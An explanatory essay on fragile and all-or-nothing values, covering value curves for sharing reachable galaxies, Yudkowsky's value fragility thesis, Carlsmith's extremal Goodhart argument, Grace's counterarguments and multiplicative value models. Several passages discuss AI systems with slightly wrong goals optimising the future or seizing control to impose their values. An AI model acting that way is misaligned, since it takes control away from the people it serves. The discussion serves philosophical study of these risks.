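# Fragile and all-or-nothing values: what a shared future is worth to each side

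## What a shared future can be worth to each side

Writers on the long-term future call a set of values fragile if, judged by those values, a world that follows slightly different ones would be worth little. Values are all-or-nothing if a world that meets them only in part is worth almost nothing. Both ideas affect how much part of the future is worth compared with the whole, and therefore how attractive compromise is to anyone who expects to share the future with people of other convictions. The resources under discussion are usually those of every star system that a civilisation from Earth could one day settle.

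Suppose two groups, one that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom, split everything within reach equally. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, puts the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, so each group controls ten billion. That is an enormous amount in absolute terms. But compared with what a group could have made of all 20 billion, its share might be worth half as much, nearly as much, or next to nothing, depending on what the group values and how that value increases as the group gets more resources.

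A value system is a consistent ranking of possible futures, and of gambles between them, held by a person or a group. Its share, s, is the fraction of all usable resources that its holders control, and its value curve, v(s), is how much controlling that share is worth to them. The curve starts at v(0) = 0 and ends at v(1) = 1, assuming that a group with everything would make the best use of it. A single fraction is a simplification because resources are not all alike. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines one faction that needs planets rich in iron and carbon and another that needs stars for energy. The two could trade and both gain without any obvious change in either share.

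### What "half as good" means

There is no direct way to measure how good a future is, so Moorhouse and MacAskill define its value using gambles. They assign 0 to extinction, in which humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor replaces it, and 1 to the best feasible future. A future in between has value p if it is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

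On this scale, equal steps are equally valuable, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is as good as going from 0.45 to 0.55. The scale also lets us compare increases in a future's value with increases in its probability. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series the essay belongs to, gives an illustration in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and the future is worth 0.1 if it does. Raising that value to 0.125 would be as good as eliminating the risk of not surviving, because 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.1.

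The method works only for rankings that obey four conditions, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made the basis of expected utility theory. Demski lists them as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. In plain words:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
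- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into two others does not change which of them is better.

Of the four axioms, continuity guarantees that every future between extinction and the best feasible one has a number. If all four hold, choosing a zero and a unit fixes the numbers, as with a temperature scale.

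Many serious moral views violate at least one condition. Some hold that certain outcomes are incomparable, neither better nor worse than each other nor equally good, which violates completeness. MacAskill grants that ruling this out is a very substantive step. A view on which no gain could justify any chance of some terrible wrong, however small, violates continuity. Someone who thinks it fairer to draw lots for an indivisible good than to give it to one of two equal claimants has reason to reject independence. And some people deny that futures are good or bad from an impartial standpoint at all, in which case there is no such value to measure. Non-consequentialists can still rank futures this way while thinking it wrong to bring about the better one by certain means, particularly by gambling with other people's lives. Calling a prospect "better" on this scale means that it is the one to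 hope for, which leaves open whether to choose it.

An older dispute concerns what the numbers measure even when the conditions hold. The economist John Harsanyi used expected utility theory to argue for utilitarianism, and Amartya Sen objected that the theory does not provide the kind of quantity Harsanyi needed. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, reconstructs the objection as the claim that the theory yields only an ordering, whereas utilitarian conclusions require amounts. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid the problem by defining amounts of value as whatever the gambles reveal. That is legitimate, but a reader who feels that some future contains "half as much good" as another, in a sense unrelated to risk, is using a different scale and may get different numbers.

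### Best feasible, near-best and mostly-great

Moorhouse and MacAskill set the top of the scale at a best feasible future rather than a perfect one. They define it as a future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how things could go, according to a well-informed probability distribution, which is roughly the best outcome in ten thousand. A near-best future, which they also call a eutopia, has more than 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has more than 50%. They use the 50% line because it is informative, though they see nothing special in it. All three terms are relative to a value system. The lovers of bliss and the lovers of wisdom each have their own best feasible future, and the same world can be near-best for the lovers of bliss and worth close to zero for the lovers of wisdom.

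A future can score close to zero on this scale and still be far better than anything that exists today. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one such future, a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, wonderfully happy, free and at peace, with nature restored and very little suffering among animals. For someone whose values grow in proportion to resources, it scores almost nothing. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would reach one 20-billionth of the best feasible future, if the other galaxies went to no very good use. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse worries that his own framing has a "missing mood", because talk of tiny fractions suggests something barren or hollow, when the joy and discovery in such a world would be real. So if one of the two groups calls its ten billion galaxies nearly worthless, it means nearly worthless compared with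 having everything, and the people living there might still have very good lives.

### The shape of the value curve

A value curve can bend in either direction or jump. The formulas below are only examples of each shape, but they show how widely the value of a shared future can vary.

| Value curve | Formula | Worth of half the resources | Smallest share worth at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | v = s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
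| Concave | v = √s | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Convex | v = s² | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Steeply convex | v = s¹⁰ | 0.001 | 0.93 |
| Low threshold | 1 from one galaxy upwards, 0 below | 1 | one 20-billionth |
| High threshold | 1 from 99% upwards, 0 below | 0 | 0.99 |

Under linear values, half the resources produce half the possible value. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so a second galaxy of happy people counts for as much as the first. Linear values are also separable, meaning that the value of each region doesn't depend on what happens in the others.

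With concave values, half the resources give more than half the value of having them all, because the first resources go to the most important things and later additions matter less. The low threshold is an extreme case. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, perhaps with a few backups. She needs only a small part of one solar system and cares little about the remaining galaxies.

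With convex values, by contrast, each additional share of resources adds more value than the last. Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the worth of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so a brain built from half of all matter has a quarter of the value of one built from all of it. He thinks agents like this are rare, and Moorhouse and MacAskill, who call such views superlinear, find them very implausible. All-or-nothing values are the extreme convex case, in which a future has almost no value until nearly everything in it matches the value system. The last row of the table shows their purest form, which the s¹⁰ curve approximates.

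Because the scale is based on gambles, the shape of the curve fully describes a group's attitude to risk. If half the resources are worth 0.71 to a group, the group should turn down any gamble that offers less than a 71% chance of everything and a worthless future otherwise. If half is worth 0.25, the group should accept any such gamble with more than a 25% chance of everything.

The curve covers only the resources within reach, so its shape can differ from the view's overall shape. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views that cap the value of the entire universe, including any distant civilisations. Such a view is concave overall. But humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total, and a small enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so the view is practically linear for sharing twenty billion galaxies.

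### Ways of sharing, and of not sharing

So far the two groups have divided the galaxies, and each does what it likes with its own. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes an unequal division. A group with fairly ordinary moral views turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, while total utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. The first group cares little about having more, and the second loses one galaxy in twenty billion, so both end up very close to the best they could have had.

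In a blend, the same resources serve a mixture of aims. Tomasik's example is a deal between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats have to go. The deal might remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists would miss least, keep some specimens of everything, and add lifelike robots and simulations that feel no pain. Tomasik supposes that each side would rate this at about 60% of complete victory. He also mentions a version in which all parties agree on one "compromise payload" and spread it uniformly through space, so that nobody can cheat by colonising more than their share.

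Some blends do much better than that. A hybrid good is a use of resources that scores highly on two value systems at once. Forethought's example is a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which would suit the two groups with their ten billion galaxies each. The example doesn't show how many such goods exist.

A contest is an attempt to win control of everything, with some chance of success and some losses from the struggle itself. In Tomasik's toy example, the ecologists and welfarists race to build the first artificial general intelligence, and he assumes the winner could then impose its values on the whole reachable future. If victory is worth 100, defeat is worth 0 and the odds are even, each side can expect 50. The example leaves out losses from the struggle, which would have to be subtracted from that figure.

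Finally, the parties can avoid fighting by agreeing beforehand to a lottery that gives one value system everything. For example, two factions might each want a single enormous brain whose value is proportional to the square of its size. If they tossed a coin for all the matter in reach, each would have an even chance of getting a value of 1, and so an expected value of 0.5, provided that the loser kept its word.

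### Two questions in one word

The lovers of wisdom might be disappointed by the equal division for two different reasons, and the word "fragile" tends to obscure the difference between them.

What a shared future is worth to each side depends partly on how it values the other side's half of the universe. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, uses "value fragility" for the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. We can measure this with the cross-value, w, which is what a unit of resources optimised for one value system is worth by the standards of another, if the second system's own best use of that unit is worth 1. If the lovers of bliss fill their half with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", which are blissful but lack autonomy and growth, w may be close to 0 for the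 lovers of wisdom. It would be higher if they also cared somewhat about pleasure, and negative if they found the machines abominable. The two sides can also have different cross-values, since a hedonist might see some value in contented sages even if a sage sees none in happiness machines.

The other reason concerns their own half. Their value curve determines how much they get from the ten billion galaxies they control, compared with what twenty billion would have given them, and the rival's taste doesn't affect this.

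If a group's values are linear, a share s of the universe gives it s from its own resources and w(1 − s) from everyone else's, where w is how much it values others' resources relative to its own. Half the universe is then worth 0.5 in total if w is 0, and 0.95 if w is 0.9. But w doesn't determine the shape of a group's value curve. Two groups may both set w at zero, valuing a rival's galaxies no more than empty ones. With half the universe, the group with linear values still gets half of all possible value, while a group with a curve like s¹⁰ gets about a thousandth.

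## The claim that value is fragile

The lovers of bliss and the lovers of wisdom want plainly different things, so each group may well find little to like in the other's galaxies. People who call value fragile think cross-value can be close to zero even when two sides agree about almost everything.

### Yudkowsky's thesis

The idea goes back to *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. The system must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to criticise and revise their moral views.

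He would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings who look nothing like us, enjoy things we cannot imagine and live lives we could never understand. He thinks the future looks like that if things go right. If nothing passes human values on, he expects a dull future, and his standard example is a universe full of paperclips.

To support the thesis, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part of it. One mind lacks boredom, the dislike of repetition. It finds the best single experience and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. Another knows which feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or found the perfect lover when it has done neither. Yudkowsky also considers a mind that values real discoveries but gives no weight to experience, so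 it keeps discovering things with nobody there to enjoy them. He doesn't know whether this last mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

In each case, he thinks losing one component makes the whole future worthless. He adds that not every component is like this, and his thesis requires only that several are. Value would work this way if it came from multiplying scores for several requirements, since a single zero makes the product zero.

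Yudkowsky argues that a mind can be very intelligent and still see nothing wrong with endless repetition, because intelligence doesn't supply the desire for novelty. An efficient maximiser tries new options only while it is likely to find something better, and then it repeats the best one it has found. Humans get bored and want novelty for its own sake. We happened to evolve this desire, and most possible maximisers would lack it. Once no mind in control wants novelty, nothing will bring it back. Yudkowsky makes a similar point to readers who consider themselves open to any values that aliens or machines might have. He says their openness is itself a human value, which a mind that wants only paperclips does not share.

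This reasoning has two steps, and each needs its own support. Yudkowsky first argues that good things appear because someone who values them acts to create them. That makes it likely that a future controlled by others would not be optimised for what we value. But such a future could still contain much of what we value. Someone may plant a garden without considering the neighbours' taste, and the neighbours may still enjoy it. To conclude that the future would be almost worthless, Yudkowsky also needs a reason to think that what we value won't arise as a by-product. His imagined minds provide one. Competition for resources may provide another, because matter made into paperclips can't also be used to house happy people.

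The thesis looks weakest when it is applied to other evolved animals. Suppose that humans die out and the descendants of octopuses build a civilisation with art, science and something like pleasure. Their goals would not come from human morals, so the thesis implies that their future would be nearly worthless. Some of Yudkowsky's readers accept this. Others would make a sacrifice to have that civilisation exist rather than none. It is also unclear where in our own ancestry value is supposed to run out, whether at *Homo erectus*, at our common ancestor with chimpanzees or further back. Anyone who would make the sacrifice thinks that natural selection could produce enough of what matters a second time, but can still agree with Yudkowsky that a future full of paperclips would be nearly worthless.

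### Fragility, reflection and divergence

Carlsmith restates the claim so that it covers any two agents. He also separates it from claims about where people's values would end up if they thought about them for longer. His definitions refer to values on reflection, the values someone would endorse after thinking long and well with full information. Slightly reworded, there are four of them:

- Value fragility: if two agents' values on reflection differ slightly, we should by default expect a future that is very intensely optimised for one agent's values to be quite low in value by the other's.
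- Extremely non-convergent reflection: if two agents differ slightly in the psychology behind their values, such as their preferences, desires and ethical convictions, we should expect them to endorse at least somewhat different values on reflection.
- Real-world divergence: if two agents differ slightly in that psychology, we should by default expect each one's intensely optimised future to be quite low in value by the other's values on reflection.
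- Multipolar value fragility: if many agents intensely optimise the future for their own values on reflection, and all of these differ at least slightly from yours, we should by default expect the result to be very low in value by your values on reflection.

Value fragility and extremely non-convergent reflection together imply real-world divergence, but either can be true without the other. All sorts of people might reach the same values after enough thought, even though any slight departure from those values would lead to a future they all found worthless. Or people might end up with somewhat different values and still like each other's best futures very much.

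Value fragility amounts to the claim that cross-value is normally low between similar value systems. It can't hold for every pair, as Carlsmith shows with one agent that wants at least one paperclip and another that wants as many as possible. The first agent gets everything it wants from the second's universe, though the second may find only a single paperclip in the first's.

How much this matters in practice depends on what powerful agents will do. They might not act on the values they would hold on reflection, but the outcome could be little better for us. An agent might fill the galaxies with paperclips, for example, even though it would have preferred staples after more thought. It matters more whether agents will optimise intensely. People want many things at once, care about how they get them, and often settle for a good result. Carlsmith regards it as a substantive assumption that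 nearly all sophisticated agents will end up maximising a single function.

Many people also feel that a future with many powerful agents would be safer than one with a single ruler, even if none of those agents shared their values. Carlsmith reports this intuition but knows of no very strong argument for it. If the agents divide the universe, and one fills its part with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks, someone who values none of these things gains nothing from the variety. Having more agents does make it more likely that one of them shares your values exactly. But the definition's condition isn't met in that case, so it doesn't show that the claim is false.

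A more promising thought is that living among others affects what agents come to value. Agents who need cooperation have reason to reward kindness and punish cruelty, and agents with different viewpoints are less likely to all overlook the same important thing. This could make a shared future better even for outsiders. It is unclear how long the effect would last, since a group with its own galaxies and mature technology may no longer need anyone's cooperation.

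### When agreement fails at the extremes

Yudkowsky's cases are illustrations. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, looks for a general argument, and the closest he finds is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. The version he uses is called extremal Goodhart. It compares two utility functions, rules that give every possible future a number, with higher numbers for better futures. U is the true function and V is slightly wrong. The argument then runs as follows:

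1. Over a limited range of familiar options, U and V are correlated.
2. Extreme optimisation for V searches much harder, through a far larger space of options.
3. In that larger space the correlation breaks down, so learning that an option has the highest possible V tells us nothing about its U.
4. The option that maximises V therefore has an expected U equal to the average U of a random option.
5. A random option, such as a random arrangement of matter and energy, is worth almost nothing by U.
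6. So we should expect the future that maximises V to be worth almost nothing by U.

Forethought gives an example of how such a correlation could break down. Hedonists think that a life goes well if it contains pleasure, and preference theorists think that it does if the person's preferences are satisfied. As long as nobody has much power to improve lives, the two groups agree on what to do, because good health serves both aims. They begin to disagree when people have more of that power. A life that someone keeps optimising for pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with fewer and fewer preferences to satisfy.

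The argument applies to similar values only if the search is extreme. Human flourishing and paperclips are such different aims that even a mild pursuit of flourishing produces few paperclips. But total utilitarians and average utilitarians, who want the highest average wellbeing, would support many of the same policies today. Carlsmith thinks aims this close diverge only under extreme optimisation, and he considers it an open question how extreme it must be for any given difference in values.

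The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which requires the correlation to vanish, not just weaken. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, describes the milder pattern with an example. Grip strength and arm strength are correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm usually has a very strong grip but not the strongest.

As a simple model, suppose that U and V have a correlation of 0.9 and follow a joint bell curve, even at the extremes. Options that score ten standard deviations above average on V will then score, on average, nine above average on U. If an average option is worth nothing and the best available option on each measure is about ten standard deviations above average, someone who maximises V gets about 90% of the highest U available. Two such value systems would disagree about which future is best but still have a cross-value of about 0.9.

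Carlsmith calls his statement of the argument imprecise and says it does not prove that values must be exactly right. The argument's defenders would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

### How much harm a small error can do

There is one condition under which maximising the wrong function is safe however powerful the search. One of the replies to Carlsmith's essay on value fragility gives the proof. Suppose that V is never more than e away from U, for any possible future. Let u* be the future that is best by U and v* the future that is best by V. Then:

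U(v*) ≥ V(v*) − e ≥ V(u*) − e

V(u*) − e ≥ U(u*) − 2e

The first line holds because V exceeds U by at most e at v*, and v* scores at least as high on V as any other future, including u*. The second holds because V falls below U by at most e at u*. Together they show that someone who maximises V loses at most 2e, measured by U. If V is within 0.01 of U everywhere, on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.02, even if the search covers every possible arrangement of the reachable universe.

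So extreme optimisation cannot turn an error that is small everywhere into a disaster. For the loss to reach 0.9, V must be at least 0.45 too high for the future it selects or at least 0.45 too low for the truly best one. Errors that large come from bad generalisation, in which a function fits the familiar cases but is badly wrong about some unfamiliar ones. An optimiser is good at finding such errors because a future that V greatly overrates is the kind that V ranks highest.

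Yudkowsky's example of bored and unbored minds fits this pattern. A value function that leaves out boredom scores every life anyone has lived almost correctly, since nobody has spent a billion years repeating one moment. But it gives a future made up only of that repetition a score near 1, while the true value, in Yudkowsky's view, is near 0. The error e is therefore almost as large as it can be, so the bound guarantees nothing.

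The proof also shows that whether value is fragile depends on what "slightly different" means. If two value systems differ slightly in that they give nearly the same value to every possible future, then value fragility is false as a matter of arithmetic. The claim can be true only if the difference is slight in some other sense, such as a small difference in people's psychology or in a written description of what they want. Yudkowsky seems to mean the description in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, where he imagines a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and claims that its value falls off rapidly as one mutates it. Changing one byte of a program can leave its output almost the same or ruin it completely. Descriptions can also be close in one language and far apart in another, so two goals that seem nearly the same to a person might be very different in the terms another mind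 uses to represent the world.

Showing that the condition holds is much harder than seeing why it would help, because "everywhere" includes futures that nobody has thought of. Checking V against familiar cases, however many, doesn't establish how it rates those futures.

### Missing components and small changes

Katja Grace (2022), writing for the research group AI Impacts, objects that none of Yudkowsky's examples shows what a small change does to value. She raises this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which examines the argument that advanced AI systems with imperfect goals would leave humanity with nothing of value. She thinks the examples show only that value doesn't survive having one of its components set to zero. That would be an odd meaning for "fragile", and it implies little about what happens if every component is present but slightly off.

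Grace compares values with faces. A face without a nose doesn't look normal, so one could call human faces fragile. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a program that has learned from many photographs almost never does. Similarly, a person trying to write down human values might forget boredom, while a system that learns values from a great deal of human behaviour would probably make different kinds of errors. She says she doesn't know how to describe a value system that is close enough to ours to result from such learning but is still catastrophic. She asks whether it would have a slightly different concept of justice, or weigh satisfaction a little too heavily against joy.

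She had made the objection before, in a shorter post. She granted that slightly wrong values might become fixed forever, but suspected that people would still recognise the result as a wonderful world, though not the best they could have designed. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied to the longer piece point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, seven weeks after it appeared.

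The extremal Goodhart argument exposes a weakness in the comparison with faces. A face-generating program produces typical faces, similar to those it learned from. An optimiser would look for the image that scores highest on the program's model of a face, and that image could be quite unlike any photograph. When researchers adjust a picture to activate part of a vision network as strongly as possible, they often get noise and strange high-frequency patterns unless they restrict the search. So good typical faces show that U and V agree on familiar cases, which the Goodhart argument already assumes.

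Grace's point about the examples still holds despite this reply. Yudkowsky's essay describes what happens when boredom is missing, but it gives no case in which every component is present with slightly wrong weights. The faces, however, don't show that learned values would stay close to ours in the futures an optimiser would choose. Under the 2e bound, the answer depends on the size of the errors in the extreme futures where U and V each reach their maximum, which nobody has measured.

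Grace also argues that an AI system's values should be compared with the range of human values. If people would still disagree somewhat after unlimited reflection, then human values cover a region and not a single point. Even one person might end up in different parts of that region, depending on accidents in how the reflection went. Putting an AI system with values inside the region in charge would be no worse, in expectation, than putting some other human in charge. She grants that this could still mean an enormous loss if your own values would have produced a far better future than a stranger's, but then the problem is not specific to AI.

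### Rivals among humans

Yudkowsky contrasted human morals with all other values. But as Carlsmith points out, the extremal Goodhart argument applies to slight differences between any two utility functions, including the differences between people's values.

Carlsmith begins with Yudkowsky's cases. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeats the best experience forever, or one in which people live in experience machines, devices that supply perfect feelings without the events those feelings are about. If they still thought so on reflection and got their way, they would destroy almost everything of value by Yudkowsky's standards. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines, but he would give up a lot to have a universe of them instead of one full of paperclips. His cross-value for his friends' future therefore seems to be well above zero.

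A more troubling example, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves people whose theories agree. Classical utilitarians want as much pleasure minus suffering as possible. After long reflection, some might decide that one pattern of experience, hedonium-1, is the most intense pleasure that matter can support, while others might settle on a slightly different pattern, hedonium-2. Today the two camps would vote the same way and give to the same charities, but if value is as sensitive as Yudkowsky claims, they could come to regard each other's galaxies as almost worthless.

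Other divisions don't require such fine distinctions. Classical and negative utilitarians think in similar ways and belong to the same communities, yet with unlimited power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. Two egoists, Bob and Sally, disagree simply because each wants good things for themselves. Such partial concerns may fade on reflection or take few resources to satisfy, but Carlsmith thinks anyone who relies on this needs to argue for it.

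Carlsmith also takes the reasoning to its limit. A person's values change a little when they read a book or fall in love. If any slight difference is fatal under extreme optimisation, then nobody can trust their future self with the universe, and only the person as they are now could bring about a good future. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. But anyone who wants to avoid it has to say how large a difference must be before it matters, and the general argument doesn't include such a threshold.

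Alexander's essay suggests why people who get along well might disagree in extreme cases. His first example is happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people are asked about meaning. In ordinary life these measures are correlated closely enough that we use one word for all of them. A child learns the word from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family or a prisoner in constant pain, and these don't determine which measure the word refers to. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness without discovering that they have slightly different concepts.

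Alexander thinks that we acquire moral concepts in much the same way. Moral systems agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, because they were all built to fit such cases. He compares them to several lines of the San Francisco Bay Area's railway, which share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then end in quite different places. He imagines the utilitarian line ending in a universe tiled with rats on heroin, and the religious line in people singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He doubts that the example of grip strength covers this, because by religious standards a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination and nowhere near second best.

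These are caricatures, which Alexander uses to show what happens when someone follows one principle as far as it goes. Most people hold several principles at once. Alexander says his own intuitions favour following all of the lines together, so he would be unhappy at any of the stations. Someone like that, given a galaxy, might not build anything that looks like the end of a line. Showing that the principles conflict therefore doesn't show whether such people would like one another's galaxies.

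A commenter on Carlsmith's essay considers population growth. If people's values hardly overlap, each additional person brings foreign values and reduces everyone else's share of power, so population growth should look bad to each of us. Yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of eight billion, though each would have ten times the relative power. The commenter concludes that something must be wrong with an argument that implies newcomers are bad merely because their values differ.

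The example does show that a smaller share of power need not leave anyone worse off. This is because other people invent things, trade and do specialised work, which increases what there is to share. But another claimant might add much less in a universe with fixed resources where every technology already exists. The commenter's point is therefore stronger for the coming decades than for the final division of the galaxies.

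### Whether reflection brings people together

Those who hope that people's values are less far apart than this usually argue that much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which people could correct through reflection, given enough time and help. Forethought accepts this but argues that it would not be enough to bring people's values together, and that the amount of agreement today is a poor guide to future agreement.

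Part of that agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health, wealth and freedom. Once everyone has plenty of these, people may disagree about what to use them for. Another part comes from social pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

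Forethought's main argument concerns what it calls free parameters, the many points on which a moral view has to take a position but which neither logic nor the facts settle. Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. The candidates include experiences that nobody has ever had and some that no human could have without becoming a different sort of being. If no moral facts exist independently of what people think, two people are extremely unlikely to choose the same experience, even after reflection.

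People who aren't utilitarians have more to settle. They need a theory of what makes a life go well, a view on whether anything else matters, and exact rates for trading one good against another. People also reflect in different ways. One person may give most weight to their intuitions and another to simplicity, and they may differ in how far they are willing to move from their present convictions. Yudkowsky thinks factual beliefs are different. In another passage that Carlsmith quotes, he observes that events contradict false predictions, but nothing corrects a mind that settles on any of countless consistent sets of values.

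This is good support for the claim that people would end up with at least somewhat different values. It is weaker evidence about how much value would be lost because of those differences. Two people may never agree on the best experience, but if each one's favourite is 95% as good as the other's by the other's standards, then using resources for one person's favourite loses 5% of their possible value by the other's standards. The haystack would be the right comparison only if everything except the needle were nearly worthless. Forethought has separate reasons for thinking that the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, and without them the free parameters don't establish that value is fragile.

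Carlsmith guesses that extremely non-convergent reflection is false under the most natural conceptions of reflection. He expects that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values. His hazy impression, when he tries to imagine the best futures of various other people, is that he would not be surprised to find them pretty great by his own reflective standards. In *An even deeper atheism*, he also calls robust convergence among humans a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The two statements are compatible, since he can expect some convergence without being able to prove it, but they leave the question open.

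Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, would make agreement more likely. People who reason well might then converge on moral truths much as they do on mathematical truths. Forethought thinks this might happen because having a truly good experience inclines people to believe that it is good. However, the correct view could be strange and demanding. People might recognise it and not care, or they might avoid learning it in case it changed what they wanted.

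Forethought describes three possibilities. In the first, almost no agents with different starting points converge on the same values. In the second, humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. In the third, a large fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems arrive at similar values. Many people hold the second view, and *Value is Fragile* fits naturally with it because it treats human morals as one inheritance to preserve. Forethought considers this view the hardest to defend if only a narrow range of futures is good. What humans have in common seems too vague to make them all agree on the same precise values, and anything strong enough to do so, such as moral facts or the felt quality of experiences, would probably lead other minds to those values too.

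The intermediate position is easier to defend if the target is broad. People might then reach somewhat different values through reflection, all of which give considerable weight to happiness, knowledge, love and variety. Each person would consider the others' ideal futures good, though not ideal, and all of them would still consider paperclips worthless. This possibility is consistent with the arguments about reflection.

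### Niceness

Even if two agents disagree completely about what is good, one of them may care how things go for the other. Carlsmith calls an agent "nice" if it places some intrinsic value on how well the future satisfies the values another agent would hold on reflection. If agent A is nice to agent B, a future that A optimises will tend to contain something B values, which raises the cross-value even without shared ideals.

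How much B gets depends on how many resources B needs. Suppose that A controls all 20 billion reachable galaxies, has linear values, and gives B's satisfaction a weight of 1% and its own a weight of 99%. If B wants only one galaxy, A loses almost nothing by providing it and gains the whole 1%, so B gets everything it wanted. But if B's values are also linear, and the two can't use the same galaxy, A loses 99 times as much as it gains from each galaxy it hands over, so it keeps them all.

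A also needs to know what B wants. Carlsmith notes that A might mix its own preferences into its idea of B's good and so get it wrong by B's standards. This is the generalisation problem again, because A's idea of what satisfies B may fit familiar cases but fail in a future unlike anything either has seen. A could avoid this by valuing B's independence and giving B resources to use as B sees fit. A then wouldn't have to work out what B would consider an ideal galaxy.

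Carlsmith thinks it plausible that some human value systems include niceness by default, at least towards certain kinds of beings. Where niceness is absent, institutions and credible promises to share power could partly substitute for it. They could also weaken a motive for seizing control that fragility would otherwise create, since an agent that expects its rivals' future to be worth almost nothing to it has much to gain by preventing that future.

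### Values for which emptiness is good enough

The extremal Goodhart argument depends on a random arrangement of matter being a disappointment. People whose main concern is to prevent suffering can view almost any such arrangement with relative calm, because a universe of paperclips, staples or bare rock contains no suffering. Carlsmith therefore excludes these values, which he calls downside-focused, from the paradigm cases of fragility.

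The exclusion depends on what the rival wants. Most ways an agent could steer the universe don't involve much suffering, but some do. An agent that ran vast numbers of miserable minds because they were useful to it would produce something far worse than rock, and its cross-value for someone focused on suffering would be strongly negative.

Such values also make two sides very unequal in what they stand to lose. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, loses nothing if a classical utilitarian fills the universe with bliss and leaves no pain in it. But the classical utilitarian loses everything if the negative utilitarian prevails and leaves the universe empty.

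## Values that multiply several requirements together

If the value of a future is the product of several scores, getting one thing wrong can ruin it, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that many moral views value the future in roughly this way, with factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A universe of happy, free people could then fall far short of the best if they were all clones of one another, and so could a universe of happy, varied beings engineered to be drones.

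An average can hide one very low score. A footnote in MacAskill's series gives six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

### A future drawn at random

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to see how often this would happen. A future has N requirements, and its score on each is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and each score independent of the others. The future's worth is the product of its scores. With three requirements, few futures are worth more than half the maximum.

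The average score on each requirement is 0.5. Because the scores are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The average worth of a future with N requirements is therefore 0.5^N, or about 0.03 for five requirements. In the table below, the row for five gives the paper's figures, except in the last column. All other values are calculated from the same model.

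| Requirements | Average worth | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Score needed on every requirement for a worth of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.00000005 | 0.0001 | 0.97 |

With five requirements, a future that is better than three quarters of the alternatives is worth only 0.034. The median future is worth about 0.009, and a few very good futures raise the average to 0.03.

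These products need rescaling to fit the scale from extinction to the best feasible future, because almost no future in the model gets close to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile here, but they define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, where the product is about 0.64. If we divide every product by 0.64, the average future is worth 0.05, and about six futures in a thousand are mostly great.

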